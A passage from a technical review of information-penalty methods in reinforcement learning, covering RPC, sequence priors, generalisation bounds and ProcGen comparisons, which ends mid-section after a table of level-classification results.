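Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with three other bottlenecks on four simulated control tasks, and with two of them on two further tasks that use camera images. They ran five random seeds. One alternative was a standard bottleneck with a fixed prior, and another added the information cost to the reward. The third used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. On the Walker task, with 0.3 bits per observation, the returns were:

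| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| Recurrent bottleneck | 1,978 |
| Bottlenecks with a fixed prior | about 530 |

At the same budget, RPC scored higher than the alternatives on almost all the tasks, especially when the budget was small. The recurrent network could in principle have learned the same strategy, but Eysenbach and colleagues suggest it was harder to train. RPC also trained about 25% faster.

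The comparison equalises the agents' information penalties, but not the amount of information they use. With a fixed prior, the penalty at every step includes information the agent could have predicted, so a limit of 0.3 bits allows less new information than it does under RPC. The result shows that prediction lets an agent behave well with a much smaller penalty, but not that an RPC agent takes less information from its observations than a standard agent with the same return.

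### Keeping a longer distance

Two driving simulations show how the penalty changes the agent's behaviour as well as its codes. In the first, the agent earned reward for driving fast and could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Overtaking requires precise information about the positions of several cars, and the agent passed fewer cars when its information budget was smaller.

In the second simulation the agent had to stay in its lane, and the reward rose with the tenth power of the distance travelled, to encourage aggressive driving. The agent used more bits per observation when it was within 15 metres of the car in front. With a budget of 0.1 bits, it stayed more than 30 metres behind, which avoided the situations that needed more bits. Taking a long straight corridor to avoid four junctions saves bits in the same way, but here the saving also made the driving safer.

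A walking robot trained with compression took longer steps, because it needed many more bits each time a foot touched the ground. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, the uncompressed agent used all 50 dimensions of its code, while an agent limited to 10 bits used 10 dimensions and one limited to 0.3 bits used 2. The 10-bit agent also used more bits for observations that raised its future return more.

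### Missing observations, attacks and heavier bodies

Eysenbach and colleagues next tested the trained agents with missing observations, which none of them had encountered in training. They withheld each observation with a fixed probability, and tried probabilities up to 1, where the agent saw nothing. RPC filled the gaps with its own predicted codes. They compared it with the recurrent bottleneck and with ordinary agents that had a separately trained model to predict either the missing states or their codes. On HalfCheetah and Walker, all the methods scored about the same with every observation present, and RPC scored higher once many were missing. This is the paper's best robustness test, because the ordinary agents also had a predictor but not a policy trained to stay where its predictor works.

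The other tests used the four-legged Ant and compared compressed agents with less compressed or uncompressed ones:

- **Attacks on the state.** An adversary shifted the robot's actual state slightly, in the direction that the critic rated worst. Over 20 sampled states, the agent with a budget of 0.3 bits withstood larger shifts than the uncompressed one.
- **Attacks on the observations.** The adversary altered what the agent observed at every step but left the real state alone. Agents that used fewer bits earned higher returns.
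- **Heavier bodies and lower friction.** Compressed agents kept more of their return as the body became heavier or the ground more slippery. The results cover five training seeds. Eysenbach and colleagues used much larger changes than earlier work had, because ordinary agents already coped with the smaller ones.

The last test involves a real distribution shift, since the agent never trained with such bodies or floors. But it covers one robot and includes no comparison with a fixed-prior bottleneck, so it cannot show whether prediction helped or whether any information penalty would have done as well. Eysenbach and colleagues do not claim that compression is the best way to achieve robustness.

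After training an agent to push an object, they also reused its learned codes by searching for one or two that would solve a new task, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. The agent followed each code's predicted course for 75 to 100 steps without using new observations. This search found solutions much faster than training from scratch, although training from scratch eventually did better on the hardest task, which involved a wall.

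### A bound on the loss from acting blind

An agent that receives no observations can still act by drawing every code from the predictor. Eysenbach and colleagues bound how much return it loses. Compare the probability of a complete episode for the sighted agent and for the blind one. The environment's responses and the policy's choice of action given a code have the same probabilities in both, so they cancel in the log-ratio. Only the sum of the c_t remains, and its average is the KL divergence between the two distributions over episodes. If this is at most C nats, Pinsker's inequality states that no event can differ in probability by more than √(C/2) between the two. For returns between 0 and R_max, it follows that

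return without observations ≥ return with observations − R_max √(C/2)

The bound is useful only if C is below 2, since otherwise it allows the blind agent to lose everything. C is the discounted total for an episode, so the average per step has to be below 2(1 − γ) nats, which is 0.02 nats when γ = 0.99. The HalfCheetah agent in the missing-observation test had a budget of 0.1 bits, or about 0.07 nats, which is more than three times that limit, so the bound does not explain its measured performance. The same paper gives a separate bound on overfitting, which the next section examines.

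### What a predictable agent gives up

Eysenbach and colleagues note that agents using few bits often receive less reward on the training task, a drawback they consider probably unavoidable. They also note that the penalty discourages exploration, because the states an agent could learn most from may be the ones it finds hardest to predict. They suggest rewarding information while the agent explores and penalising it only when training the final policy, but they did not test this.

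A predicted prior can also harm generalisation, because it leaves predictable information unpenalised. Suppose an agent trains on 200 mazes, each with 20 junctions where left and right are equally likely to be correct, and the colour of the walls identifies the maze. An agent that reads each turn from the junction itself incurs a penalty of 1 bit per junction, or 20 bits per maze. An agent that recognises the maze incurs about 7.6 bits at the start and nothing afterwards, because a predictor that has learned all 200 routes can predict every later code. Under a fixed prior, the memorising agent would have no such advantage, because its encoder would still have to transmit each turn. A predicted prior can therefore favour memorised routes once a maze has eight or more junctions. None of the RPC experiments trains an agent on one set of levels and tests it on another, so they cannot show how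 often this happens.

*RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to images. It uses a predicted prior to train a world model, a network that simulates the environment, and trains the policy inside that model. The penalty shapes the codes but is not part of the policy's reward, so the agent has no incentive to avoid informative states. The images on a background television can't be predicted from the agent's last code, so the encoder uses fewer bits by ignoring them. After 15,000 steps, a real robot trained this way reached its goal past two televisions in 62.5% of attempts, while an agent whose model reconstructed whole images never did.

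However, Zhu and colleagues warn that their encoder may behave erratically on backgrounds unlike those in training. When they moved agents from plain backgrounds to videos, they had to retrain the encoder on data from the new setting, and it then recovered nearly all of its performance within 50,000 steps.

A predictor can also be too weak to be useful. Islam and Huber (2026) argue in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* that when every image shows nearly the whole state, a world model can rely on the image instead of learning to predict well. They hid random patches of the image during training, which improved planning on three of four control tasks and made almost no difference on the fourth. Their method puts no information penalty on the policy, but it addresses a weakness that any predicted prior may share.

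### Simple sequences of actions

An agent's actions may be predictable even when its observations are not. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, therefore compare each action with a prediction based only on the agent's recent actions:

r_t − β[log π(a_t|s_t) − log q(a_t|recent actions)]

Here q is a default policy whose only input is the agent's recent actions. In the T-shaped maze, a perfect run used 15 bits when the default policy had no input. With the last five moves as input, the default policy can predict the moves up the stem and along the arm, so only the turn at the junction uses any bits. The total is 1 bit, the same as for a default policy that takes the agent's position as input.

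Saanum and colleagues built two versions. In SPAC, a transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns to predict the actions. LZ-SAC compresses the sequence with LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program, and penalises each action by the length it adds to the compressed result. LZ4 follows fixed rules, so the agent does not have to adapt to a changing predictor.

LZ-SAC and SPAC were both tested on eight control tasks with five seeds. LZ-SAC learned faster than soft actor-critic on most tasks and matched it on the rest. SPAC achieved about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopping, running and walking robots, but it had the highest return per bit on five of the eight tasks. SPAC held some motors at a constant setting and switched others between two extremes.

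With noisy observations, LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every noise level, but it fell to 28% of its noise-free return, compared with 30% for soft actor-critic. Most of its lead under noise came from its higher noise-free return. SPAC and MIRACLE, the earlier method with a learned marginal, had lower returns to begin with but lost a smaller share of them.

In another test, the agents chose the first 15 actions normally and then drew the rest from the action prior alone. The transformer generally did best, but LZ4 came close on running tasks without any training on them. A running gait repeats, so continuing the pattern keeps the robot moving for a while. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) drives each joint with a simple oscillator, without using observations. With only tens of parameters, this method learned locomotion that transferred from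 simulation to a real robot. So locomotion is an unusually favourable setting for methods that reward predictability, and most of the evidence for RPC and sequence priors comes from it.

### A larger comparison

You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, ran RPC and LZ-SAC again alongside their own method, TERL. They used 20 seeds on six locomotion tasks and built all the methods in the table on the same soft actor-critic code:

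| Task | Soft actor-critic | RPC | LZ-SAC | TERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 85 | 26 | 5 | 137 |
| Hopper Stand | 683 | 568 | 593 | 920 |
| Walker Walk | 962 | 940 | 939 | 972 |
| Cheetah Run | 811 | 772 | 787 | 842 |
| Humanoid Walk | 317 | 53 | 1 | 479 |
| Quadruped Walk | 738 | 842 | 595 | 918 |

RPC scored below soft actor-critic on five of the six tasks, most clearly on the two humanoid robots, H1 and Humanoid. LZ-SAC scored below soft actor-critic on all six, including three tasks that Saanum and colleagues had also used. The two studies trained with different settings, so the original gains may depend on tuning.

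RPC kept a slightly larger share of its score than soft actor-critic when conditions changed. With the body 50% heavier, RPC kept 78.7% and soft actor-critic kept 73.2%. At half the normal weight, they kept 73.7% and 69.7% respectively. But this small advantage does not make up for RPC's much lower starting score. With moderate noise in the observations, RPC averaged 0.57 and soft actor-critic averaged 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the best method's score on each task.

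TERL did better than both, but it does not limit information. It rewards actions that a network can predict from the previous action and the codes of two successive states. This lowers H(A|S), which can increase I(S;A). TERL's robustness is therefore evidence that regular movement makes policies robust, and an information penalty sometimes produces such movement as a by-product.

In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) pursue predictability for a different reason, to let people and other robots anticipate what an agent will do. They penalise the average uncertainty about the agent's next state given its past ones. An agent can keep this penalty low by following one fixed route through each training maze, even if it has learned nothing that would help in a new one.

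## Why using less information might reduce overfitting, and when it need not

The case for information penalties rests on a simple intuition: a policy that has taken little from its training levels cannot have memorised them. Several theorems make this precise, but they measure different kinds of information, and most of them do not measure what the KL penalty limits. It helps to give three quantities separate names:

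- State information, I(S;Z), is what the code reveals about the current state. The KL penalty is an upper bound on it.
- Level information is what the code reveals about which training level the agent is in. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot exceed state information at any one step, so the KL penalty limits it too.
- Training-set information is what the trained network reveals about the levels it trained on. Someone who had only the network might be able to reconstruct some of the training mazes from it. A penalty on codes or actions does not limit this quantity.

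### Few bits per decision, but a long rule

Two agents could be trained on the same 200 mazes, each with 20 junctions. The correct route through each maze has ten left and ten right turns in random order. Every junction has an arrow pointing the correct way and its own pattern of bricks. One agent's encoder reads the arrow. The other agent's encoder recognises the bricks and looks up the turn in a table stored in its weights. Both encoders pass on one of two codes, "left" or "right".

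| | Reads the arrow | Looks up the bricks |
|---|---|---|
| State information per junction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Level information per junction | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Training-set information | close to 0 bits | about 3,500 bits |
| Correct turns in training mazes | 100% | 100% |
| Correct turns in new mazes | 100% | 50% |

Level information is zero because left turns are equally common in every maze. Ten left and ten right turns can be ordered in 184,756 ways, so each stored route adds about 17.5 bits to the weights. Both agents have the same KL penalty.

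A short rule can also take many bits to follow. For example, "Type the number on the sign" uses 13.3 bits per decision if the sign is equally likely to show any of 10,000 numbers.

Bertran and colleagues give an example in which memorising requires no observations. In each round of a game, the agent pulls one of several levers, and one lever pays more often than the others. A training level fixes in advance which levers will pay after any sequence of pulls, so an agent that trains on a single level can memorise a winning sequence and follow it by keeping count of the rounds. Suppose there are 50 levers, of which one pays 60% of the time and the rest pay 10%. An agent that has memorised a paying lever for each round, chosen at random among those that pay, wins almost every round in training and about 16% of rounds on a new level. Always pulling the best lever would win 60%.

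### A bound based on training-set information

Most of the theory starts from a theorem in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017). A learning algorithm receives a training set L of n independent examples from some distribution and outputs a hypothesis W, such as a trained network. If W did not depend on L, the examples would be a fair test of it, and the expected gap between its performance on them and on the whole distribution would be zero. Training makes W depend on L, and the mutual information I(L;W) between them limits how large the expected gap can be.

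The derivation is short. Let σ describe how much a fixed hypothesis's score varies between examples; for scores within a range of width D, σ = D/2 is enough. With W independent of the examples, the gap would vary around zero by about σ/√n. A standard inequality for KL divergence then gives, for any number λ,

I(L;W) ≥ λ E[gap] − λ²σ²/(2n)

The right-hand side is largest at λ = n E[gap]/σ², where it equals n E[gap]²/(2σ²). Rearranging gives

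|E[gap]| ≤ √(2σ² × I(L;W)/n)

Bertran and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning by treating each level as one example:

gap ≤ √(2D² × MI(L,π)/|L|)

Here |L| is the number of training levels, D is the width of a range containing every possible return, and MI(L,π) is the training-set information, which is the mutual information in nats between the set of training levels and the learned policy. The training levels must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the test levels. With returns between 0 and 1, 200 training levels and 1 nat of training-set information, the bound is 0.1.

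The printed formula differs from Xu and Raginsky's theorem in two ways that partly cancel. Its proof uses σ = D where D/2 is enough, which doubles the bound. The formula is also stated for the average size of the gap, while the cited theorem covers only the size of the average gap, where positive and negative gaps offset each other. Xu and Raginsky's version for the average size adds ln 2 to the information. With both corrections, the example gives 0.065 instead of 0.1. The difference matters most near zero information, where the printed bound approaches zero even though a policy chosen before training will do a little better or worse on 200 particular levels by chance.

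The bound soon becomes useless. With 200 levels, it exceeds the full range of returns once training-set information passes 100 nats, or about 0.7 bits per level. For the agent with the brick table, the bound is 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is consistent with complete failure but doesn't imply it.

Xu and Raginsky also point out that I(L;W) cannot exceed the entropy of the output. Choosing one policy from a fixed set of 1,000 therefore reveals at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, about the training levels. The printed bound is then 0.26 for 200 levels, however many bits each policy uses per decision. The theorem is a form of Occam's razor that favours short rules, which need not use little of the current observation.

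Since training-set information is an average over possible training sets, a low value does not exclude an occasional disaster. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, proved that if the output reveals at most d bits about m examples, then

P(|gap| > ε) < (d + 1)/(2mε² − 1)

They also constructed a learner that reveals only a constant number of bits but still has an error of at least one half with probability 1/m. For example, suppose that with probability 1/200 a training run memorises one bit about every one of its 200 levels, and otherwise it ignores them all. It then reveals 1 bit on average.

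Weights can also contain information that never affects behaviour, because networks with different weights may choose the same actions. For this reason, *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) looks for bounds based on the information in a network's predictions instead of its weights.

Training can directly penalise the information that the learned weights contain about the training set. Xu and Raginsky consider an algorithm that minimises the training loss plus a multiple of this information, I(L;W). They then replace I(L;W) with an upper bound, the KL divergence between the distribution of learned weights and a fixed distribution. Minimum Description Length Control applies a penalty of this form to the default policy's weights. InfoBot, IBAC and RPC have no such penalty.

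### Level information is a warning sign, not a bound

Garcin and colleagues restate the bound of Bertran and colleagues, but then estimate level information, using a classifier that predicts the level from the agent's internal code. Level information cannot replace the information term in the bound. It is at most ln|L|, or 5.3 nats for 200 levels, so substituting it would imply that the gap never exceeds 0.23. But if only a perfect run earns the reward of 1, the earlier agent that recognises each training maze by the colour of its walls has a return of 1 in training and almost 0 in new mazes, a gap of almost 1.

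Level information can still be a useful warning sign, and Garcin and colleagues found that it correlated with the measured gap. It detects an agent that identifies the whole maze but can miss one that recognises junctions separately, like the agent with the brick table.

### The bitrate lemma in Robust Predictable Control

Eysenbach and colleagues state a bound that uses the quantity their method penalises. They assume that a string of b random bits describes each environment and that the test environment comes from the training distribution. If C is the policy's bitrate, their lemma reads

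P(|return in one environment − average return| > ε) ≤ (C + 1)/(2bε² − 1)

The proof directly applies the theorem of Bassily and colleagues, with C in place of d and b in place of m. Neither substitution is justified. The bitrate measures how much information the codes contain about states, while d measures how much information the trained policy contains about its training data. The bits that describe a single environment are also not separate examples, and the return is not an average over them.

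A simple example shows that the lemma is false as stated. Suppose the first of 1,000 bits determines whether the left or the right door gives a reward of 1, and the other 999 describe the wallpaper. A policy that always takes the left door has a bitrate of zero. Its return is 0 or 1 in every environment and 0.5 on average, so the two always differ by more than 0.4. According to the lemma, the probability of such a difference is at most 0.3%.

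The lemma would need a further assumption, for instance that each return is an average of many independent parts. RPC's measured robustness to missing observations and heavier bodies does not depend on the lemma, but the lemma cannot explain it.

### The dispute over compression in supervised learning

Researchers had already argued about the same question for classifiers. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that deep networks compress their inputs during ordinary training, and that this helps explain why they generalise. Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018 in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, finding that compression depended on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. Networks with the saturating function tanh compressed their inputs, but networks with the more common ReLU generally did not, and these could still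 generalise.

Those findings are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning with an explicit information penalty. They are evidence that networks can generalise without compressing, but they don't establish whether forcing a network to compress would help it. Part of the dispute was also about measurement, because the mutual information between a continuous input and a noiseless code can be infinite. Noisy bottlenecks avoid this problem.

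Whether compression is enough for generalisation is a separate question. A later conjecture by Shwartz-Ziv and others held that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ))/(2n))

with I(X;Z) in bits. The intuition is that a code of k bits distinguishes about 2^k situations. Each bit removed from the code halves the number of situations for which the rest of the network has to learn an answer, so fewer examples are enough.

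The argument assumes that the encoder does not depend on the training data. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) proved that compressed inputs make learning easier, but concluded that arguments of this kind cannot explain networks that learn their features from the same data. For example, an encoder can act as a lookup table that memorises random labels for 1,000 training images and passes on one bit. With δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap between training and test error to about 0.05, but the classifier makes no errors in training and is wrong on half of new images.

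Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by adding the missing quantity. When the encoder φ learns from the training data, the main term of their bound is proportional to

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;data))/n)

The first quantity is the information the code carries about the input beyond what the label Y accounts for. The second is the information the encoder carries about the training data, which is zero if the encoder was fixed beforehand. An information penalty limits only the first, so the second can still grow.

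Their theorem applies to every layer, and the layer with the smallest value gives the bound. In an ordinary noiseless network, later layers carry less information about the input, but they have more layers before them, which can hold information about the training data. A bottleneck should therefore help most when it compresses heavily and sits behind an encoder that has learned little from the training levels, such as one trained on other data and then frozen. The bound also contains a term that grows with the randomness of the code, so it suits ordinary noiseless classifiers better than methods like IBAC, which use noisy codes.

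In experiments on a range of architectures, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that estimates of the main quantities in their bounds were strong predictors of the generalisation gap. They describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one. This is consistent with Saxe and colleagues' finding that some networks generalised without compressing.

The theorem does not apply directly to an agent that learns by trial and error, because it requires independent labelled examples. Successive observations in an episode resemble each other and depend on the agent's own actions, so a million frames from 200 levels provide less information about new levels than a million independent examples would. Imitation learning, in which an agent copies demonstrations, is closer to the supervised setting. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) bounds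 the gap using the same two quantities, the conditional information in the code and the information the parameters contain about the training data. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) combines a bottleneck guarantee with earlier results on imitation. The first paper also argues that more randomness in the output for a given input makes the training landscape flatter and lowers the bound. If so, some of the benefit of a noisy policy could come from the noise itself.

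### A small gap with poor returns

These theorems bound only the gap between training and test return, so a penalty is worthwhile only if it reduces the gap by more than it reduces the training return. With 200 training levels and returns between 0 and 1, lowering the policy's information about the training set from 4 nats to 1 reduces the bound of Bertran and colleagues from 0.2 to 0.1. The guaranteed test return then improves only if the training return falls by less than 0.1.

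A policy can have no gap between training and test returns and still do poorly on both, as a random policy does. Garcin and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on ProcGen. When they chose training levels specifically to keep level information low, they got the smallest gap of the sampling strategies they compared, but the loss of training performance outweighed the benefit.

### When the test levels come from a different distribution

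The bounds of Xu and Raginsky, Bertran and colleagues, and Kawaguchi and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so they do not apply when a policy is tested on slippery floors or larger mazes that were absent from training. Igl and colleagues concede that more compression "does not guarantee robustness" when the distribution shifts, but they expect it to help in most environments because something usually stays constant, such as the laws of physics.

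Using less information could plausibly reduce overfitting to details that vary in training and never matter. If the walls come in many colours and the agent's code Z does not depend on wall colour, a new colour may well make no difference. But a feature that stays the same throughout training contributes nothing to I(S;Z), so the penalty does not discourage the encoder from being sensitive to it. If every training maze has grey walls, an encoder that is highly sensitive to colour incurs the same penalty as one that is insensitive to it, and blue walls could then produce almost any code.

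A shift can also make discarded information important. In CoinRun's training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward. Going right requires no information about the coin. To go to the coin, the agent needs one code for a coin on the right and another for a coin on the left. Under a standard normal prior, the penalty applies to such a signal at every step, even if the signal never changes. The penalty therefore favours "go right", the rule that fails when the coin moves. A learned prior could remove the penalty on the constant signal, and the two rules would then be penalised equally.

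Moving the coin in a few training levels may not correct this. Suppose one choice between left and right decides each level, the reward is 1, and the coin is on the left in one level out of ten. This is the earlier example with a common and a rare state, so a large enough β makes the agent always go right. A smaller β is enough when the coin is on the left less often.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports this behaviour in agents trained on CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end of the level and tested with it elsewhere. The agents still handled obstacles competently, but they generally ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. They were trained without an information penalty, so the experiment shows that the failure occurs but not that compression makes it more likely. Tests on held-out CoinRun levels can't show whether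 it does, because the coin is at the right-hand end in those too.

A bound that covers distribution shift needs an extra term. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives such a bound for agents that group many states into one abstract state, much as an encoder gives many states the same code. The error in the predicted rewards is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures the detail lost by grouping states, and the second how much the rewards of the abstract states differ between training and test. For an abstract state such as "at the right-hand end", the reward is 10 in training and 0 once the coin has moved, so the second term is as large as the reward. Adding more training levels with the coin in its usual place would not reduce this term.

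*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* considers policies trained on several tasks and then applied to new ones without further training. Its bound on the generalisation error depends on excess information, the information in the code that does not help to predict the policy. The analysis also measures how similar the tasks are by comparing their action distributions, rewards and dynamics. This comparison is essential because low excess information alone cannot guarantee success on a new task. A code that carries only "go right" has no excess information, and neither does the code of the agent with the brick table.

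A similar problem arises when the reward changes. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) presents a method that discards information that does not affect the reward, which makes the agent robust to distracting backgrounds. According to the paper, however, information useless for one task may be essential for another, and the agent has to relearn its code when the reward changes.

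## Tests on unseen levels from the training distribution

The bounds in the previous section apply to held-out levels, so an information penalty should reduce overfitting here if it does so anywhere. Most of the evidence comes from CoinRun and the ProcGen suite, which includes a version of CoinRun.

### IBAC-SNI in its designers' tests

Igl and colleagues first tested the noisy bottleneck on a classifier. Each input is a list of 100 numbers from one of five classes, and it contains two patterns that reveal the class. A long, noisy pattern fills the whole list, and a short pattern of 20 numbers overwrites part of it at one of three positions. Only the short patterns carry over to the test data, so the test error measures how much a classifier has relied on the long ones. Every classifier fitted the training data perfectly, and most regularisation methods led to similar test errors. The bottleneck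 did better when training examples were scarce, and when the long patterns were only slightly less general than the short ones. An agent is also likely to have scarce data early in training, because it has mostly seen states near its starting position.

In the grid world Multiroom, the agent sees the whole grid and has to pass through one, two or three rooms to reach a goal. Every episode has a new random layout, so an agent that cannot generalise between layouts hardly learns. Over 30 seeds, IBAC-SNI reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. Other methods solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones.

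Most of this gain seems to come from the bottleneck, since agents with a bottleneck learned the task much better than agents without one. Selective noise injection (SNI), which turns off the bottleneck's noise while the agent acts, helped further in layouts with more rooms. It slightly hurt performance with a single room, because the extra randomness was useful there. But Multiroom has no separate test levels, so the experiment measures how well agents learn from varied layouts, not whether they overfit to a fixed set.

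CoinRun does have separate test levels. The agents trained on 500 levels and were tested on new levels of the highest difficulty, with three seeds per method. All of them, including the baseline, also used weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, and data augmentation, which covered random rectangles of each image with random colours. Three results help to separate the contributions:

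- **Weight decay and augmentation** alone beat the previous best agent, which had used both together with batch normalisation, a method that rescales the signals inside the network.
- **Other noisy methods** lowered the test score when added to this baseline. Dropout did so even with SNI, although SNI reduced the damage.
- **IBAC-SNI** significantly outperformed the baseline, and SNI accounted for much of the difference between IBAC with and without it.

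The failure of dropout makes it less likely that any noisy layer would have produced the same gain. As with InfoBot, though, isolating the effect of the information penalty would require testing an agent with fixed noise and no penalty.

Igl and colleagues also trained agents without weight decay and augmentation. The bottleneck still made learning faster, but the score on unseen levels fell as training went on, and they report that the bottleneck "does not prevent overfitting by itself". They suggest that an agent with the bottleneck learns general features early but still overfits later. The CoinRun result therefore supports using a bottleneck with other regularisation, but not instead of it.

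### IBAC-SNI on ProcGen

In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) compared IBAC-SNI with their own method on all 16 ProcGen games. They ran IBAC-SNI with the code and settings that Igl and colleagues had released. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and each score is an average over ten seeds.

UCB-DrAC alters each image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and penalises the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the original and altered images. It also penalises any difference between the two value estimates. During training, a bandit algorithm chooses among eight kinds of alteration. Like a bottleneck, the method makes the policy ignore part of what it observes, but the designer lists the candidate details to ignore, whereas a bottleneck only limits how much information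 gets through.

The table summarises scores on unseen levels across the 16 games, with each score given as a percentage of plain PPO's score in the same game. Crop-DrAC is a simpler version that always crops.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | 102.9 | 86.2 |
| Crop-DrAC | 132.7 | 114.0 |
| UCB-DrAC | 139.7 | 118.5 |

IBAC-SNI scored below plain PPO in 10 of the 16 games, although it also used weight decay and data augmentation, which PPO did not. On ProcGen's version of CoinRun, IBAC-SNI scored 8.7 and PPO scored 8.5, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

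The scores on training levels make the result worse for the bottleneck. Here are six of the games:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, unseen | IBAC-SNI, training | IBAC-SNI, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 0.8 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 4.9 |
| BossFight | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| CoinRun | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

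In BigFish, IBAC-SNI scored more than twice as high as PPO on training levels but a fifth as high on unseen levels. Its generalisation gap, which the method was designed to narrow, was wider than PPO's in ten games.

Some of IBAC-SNI's good results are also hard to believe. In five of the six games where it beat PPO on unseen levels, it scored higher on those levels than on the levels it had trained on. In Heist, it scored twice as high. In Maze, a success earns 10 and a failure earns nothing, but the reported average over ten runs is 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because scores capped at 10 can't vary that much and still average 10.0. Without Heist and Maze, IBAC-SNI's mean falls to about 76% of PPO's.

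Heist would distort the mean even if its figures were right, because PPO scored only 2.4 there, less than the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play. Dividing a moderate score by PPO's makes it look like a very large improvement.

The comparison puts IBAC-SNI at a disadvantage. Raileanu and colleagues tuned UCB-DrAC's settings for ProcGen, but for IBAC-SNI they used the penalty weight that had worked best on CoinRun, β = 0.0001, in every game. Games differ in how much an agent needs to observe, so a single β may be too strong for some and too weak for others. Better tuning might have raised IBAC-SNI's scores. The experiment does show that the CoinRun settings do not carry over to other games.

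### DRIBO and the information that two views share

Fan and Li (2022), in *DRIBO*, built a bottleneck that makes direct use of augmentation. Their method alters each observation in two random ways and treats the results as two views of the same scene. Whatever the views share counts as relevant to the task, and whatever appears in only one of them counts as irrelevant. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the codes for the two views O₁ and O₂, the method maximises

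I(Z₁;Z₂) − β D(p(z₁|o₁)‖p(z₂|o₂))

with the divergence averaged over both orders. The encoder also receives the previous code and action, which the formula leaves out. The first term rewards codes that keep the shared information. The second compares the code for one view with the code for the other, where IBAC compares each code with a fixed prior. Splitting the logarithm in the usual way shows what it limits:

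I(Z₁;O₁|O₂) ≤ E[D(p(z₁|o₁)‖p(z₂|o₂))]

The left-hand side is the information that the first code carries about its own view beyond what the second view reveals. Information present in both views is not penalised. If the alteration is a slight shift of the image, both views of a maze show nearly the same walls in the same colours, so the code can identify the training maze without penalty. If the alteration changes colours, the code is penalised for recording the colour of the walls but not their layout. The choice of alteration therefore determines what the bottleneck removes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, describe augmentation in similar methods as a way to supply prior knowledge about what should not affect the agent's behaviour.

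On ProcGen, with ten seeds, DRIBO averaged higher scores on unseen levels than PPO and several augmentation methods, including UCB-DrAC. The closest competitor was IDAAC, which uses no augmentation. IDAAC trains separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, and trains the policy's features so that an adversarial network cannot predict from them which of two observations came first in an episode. This removes information about how far the agent has progressed through a level.

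DRIBO scored higher than IDAAC in 9 of the 16 games. Relative to the PPO scores of Raileanu and colleagues, IDAAC had the higher mean over the suite (about 171% to DRIBO's 158%), but DRIBO had the higher median (about 146% to 132%). These figures take PPO's score in Dodgeball as 1.7, because the 11.7 printed in both papers does not fit the published averages. IDAAC's higher mean comes from BigFish and Plunder, where it scored more than four times as much as PPO. DRIBO's largest advantages over IDAAC were in Heist (7.7 to 3.5) and Maze (8.5 to 5.6).

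Fan and Li report that DRIBO tends to beat IDAAC in games whose episodes have similar lengths in every level. In these games, knowing how many steps remain also helps on new levels, and DRIBO keeps that information while IDAAC discards it. DRIBO did worse than other augmentation methods in a few games where the layout stays fixed throughout an episode. It is trained to give different moments different codes, even when they show the same layout.

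DRIBO's ProcGen scores are the best of any method here with an explicit information penalty, but it is unclear whether the penalty is responsible. DRIBO also uses an encoder with memory, augmentation, and extra training to predict one view's code from the other's. On ProcGen, Fan and Li varied only the length of the observation sequences used in training, and longer sequences worked better. They removed the KL term only in control tasks with video backgrounds.

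### Measuring what agents know about the level

Measuring level information tests the theory more directly than comparing scores does. To measure it on ProcGen, Garcin and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict the current level, out of 200, from the agent's code for a single observation. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

The experiments used PPO agents trained with different rules for choosing the next training level. Uniform sampling chooses each level with equal probability. Value-loss sampling favours levels where the agent's value estimates are still inaccurate. A third rule chooses levels to keep level information low.

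| Sampling rule | Classifier names the right level |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 49% |
| Value loss | 34% |
| Lowest level information | 23% |

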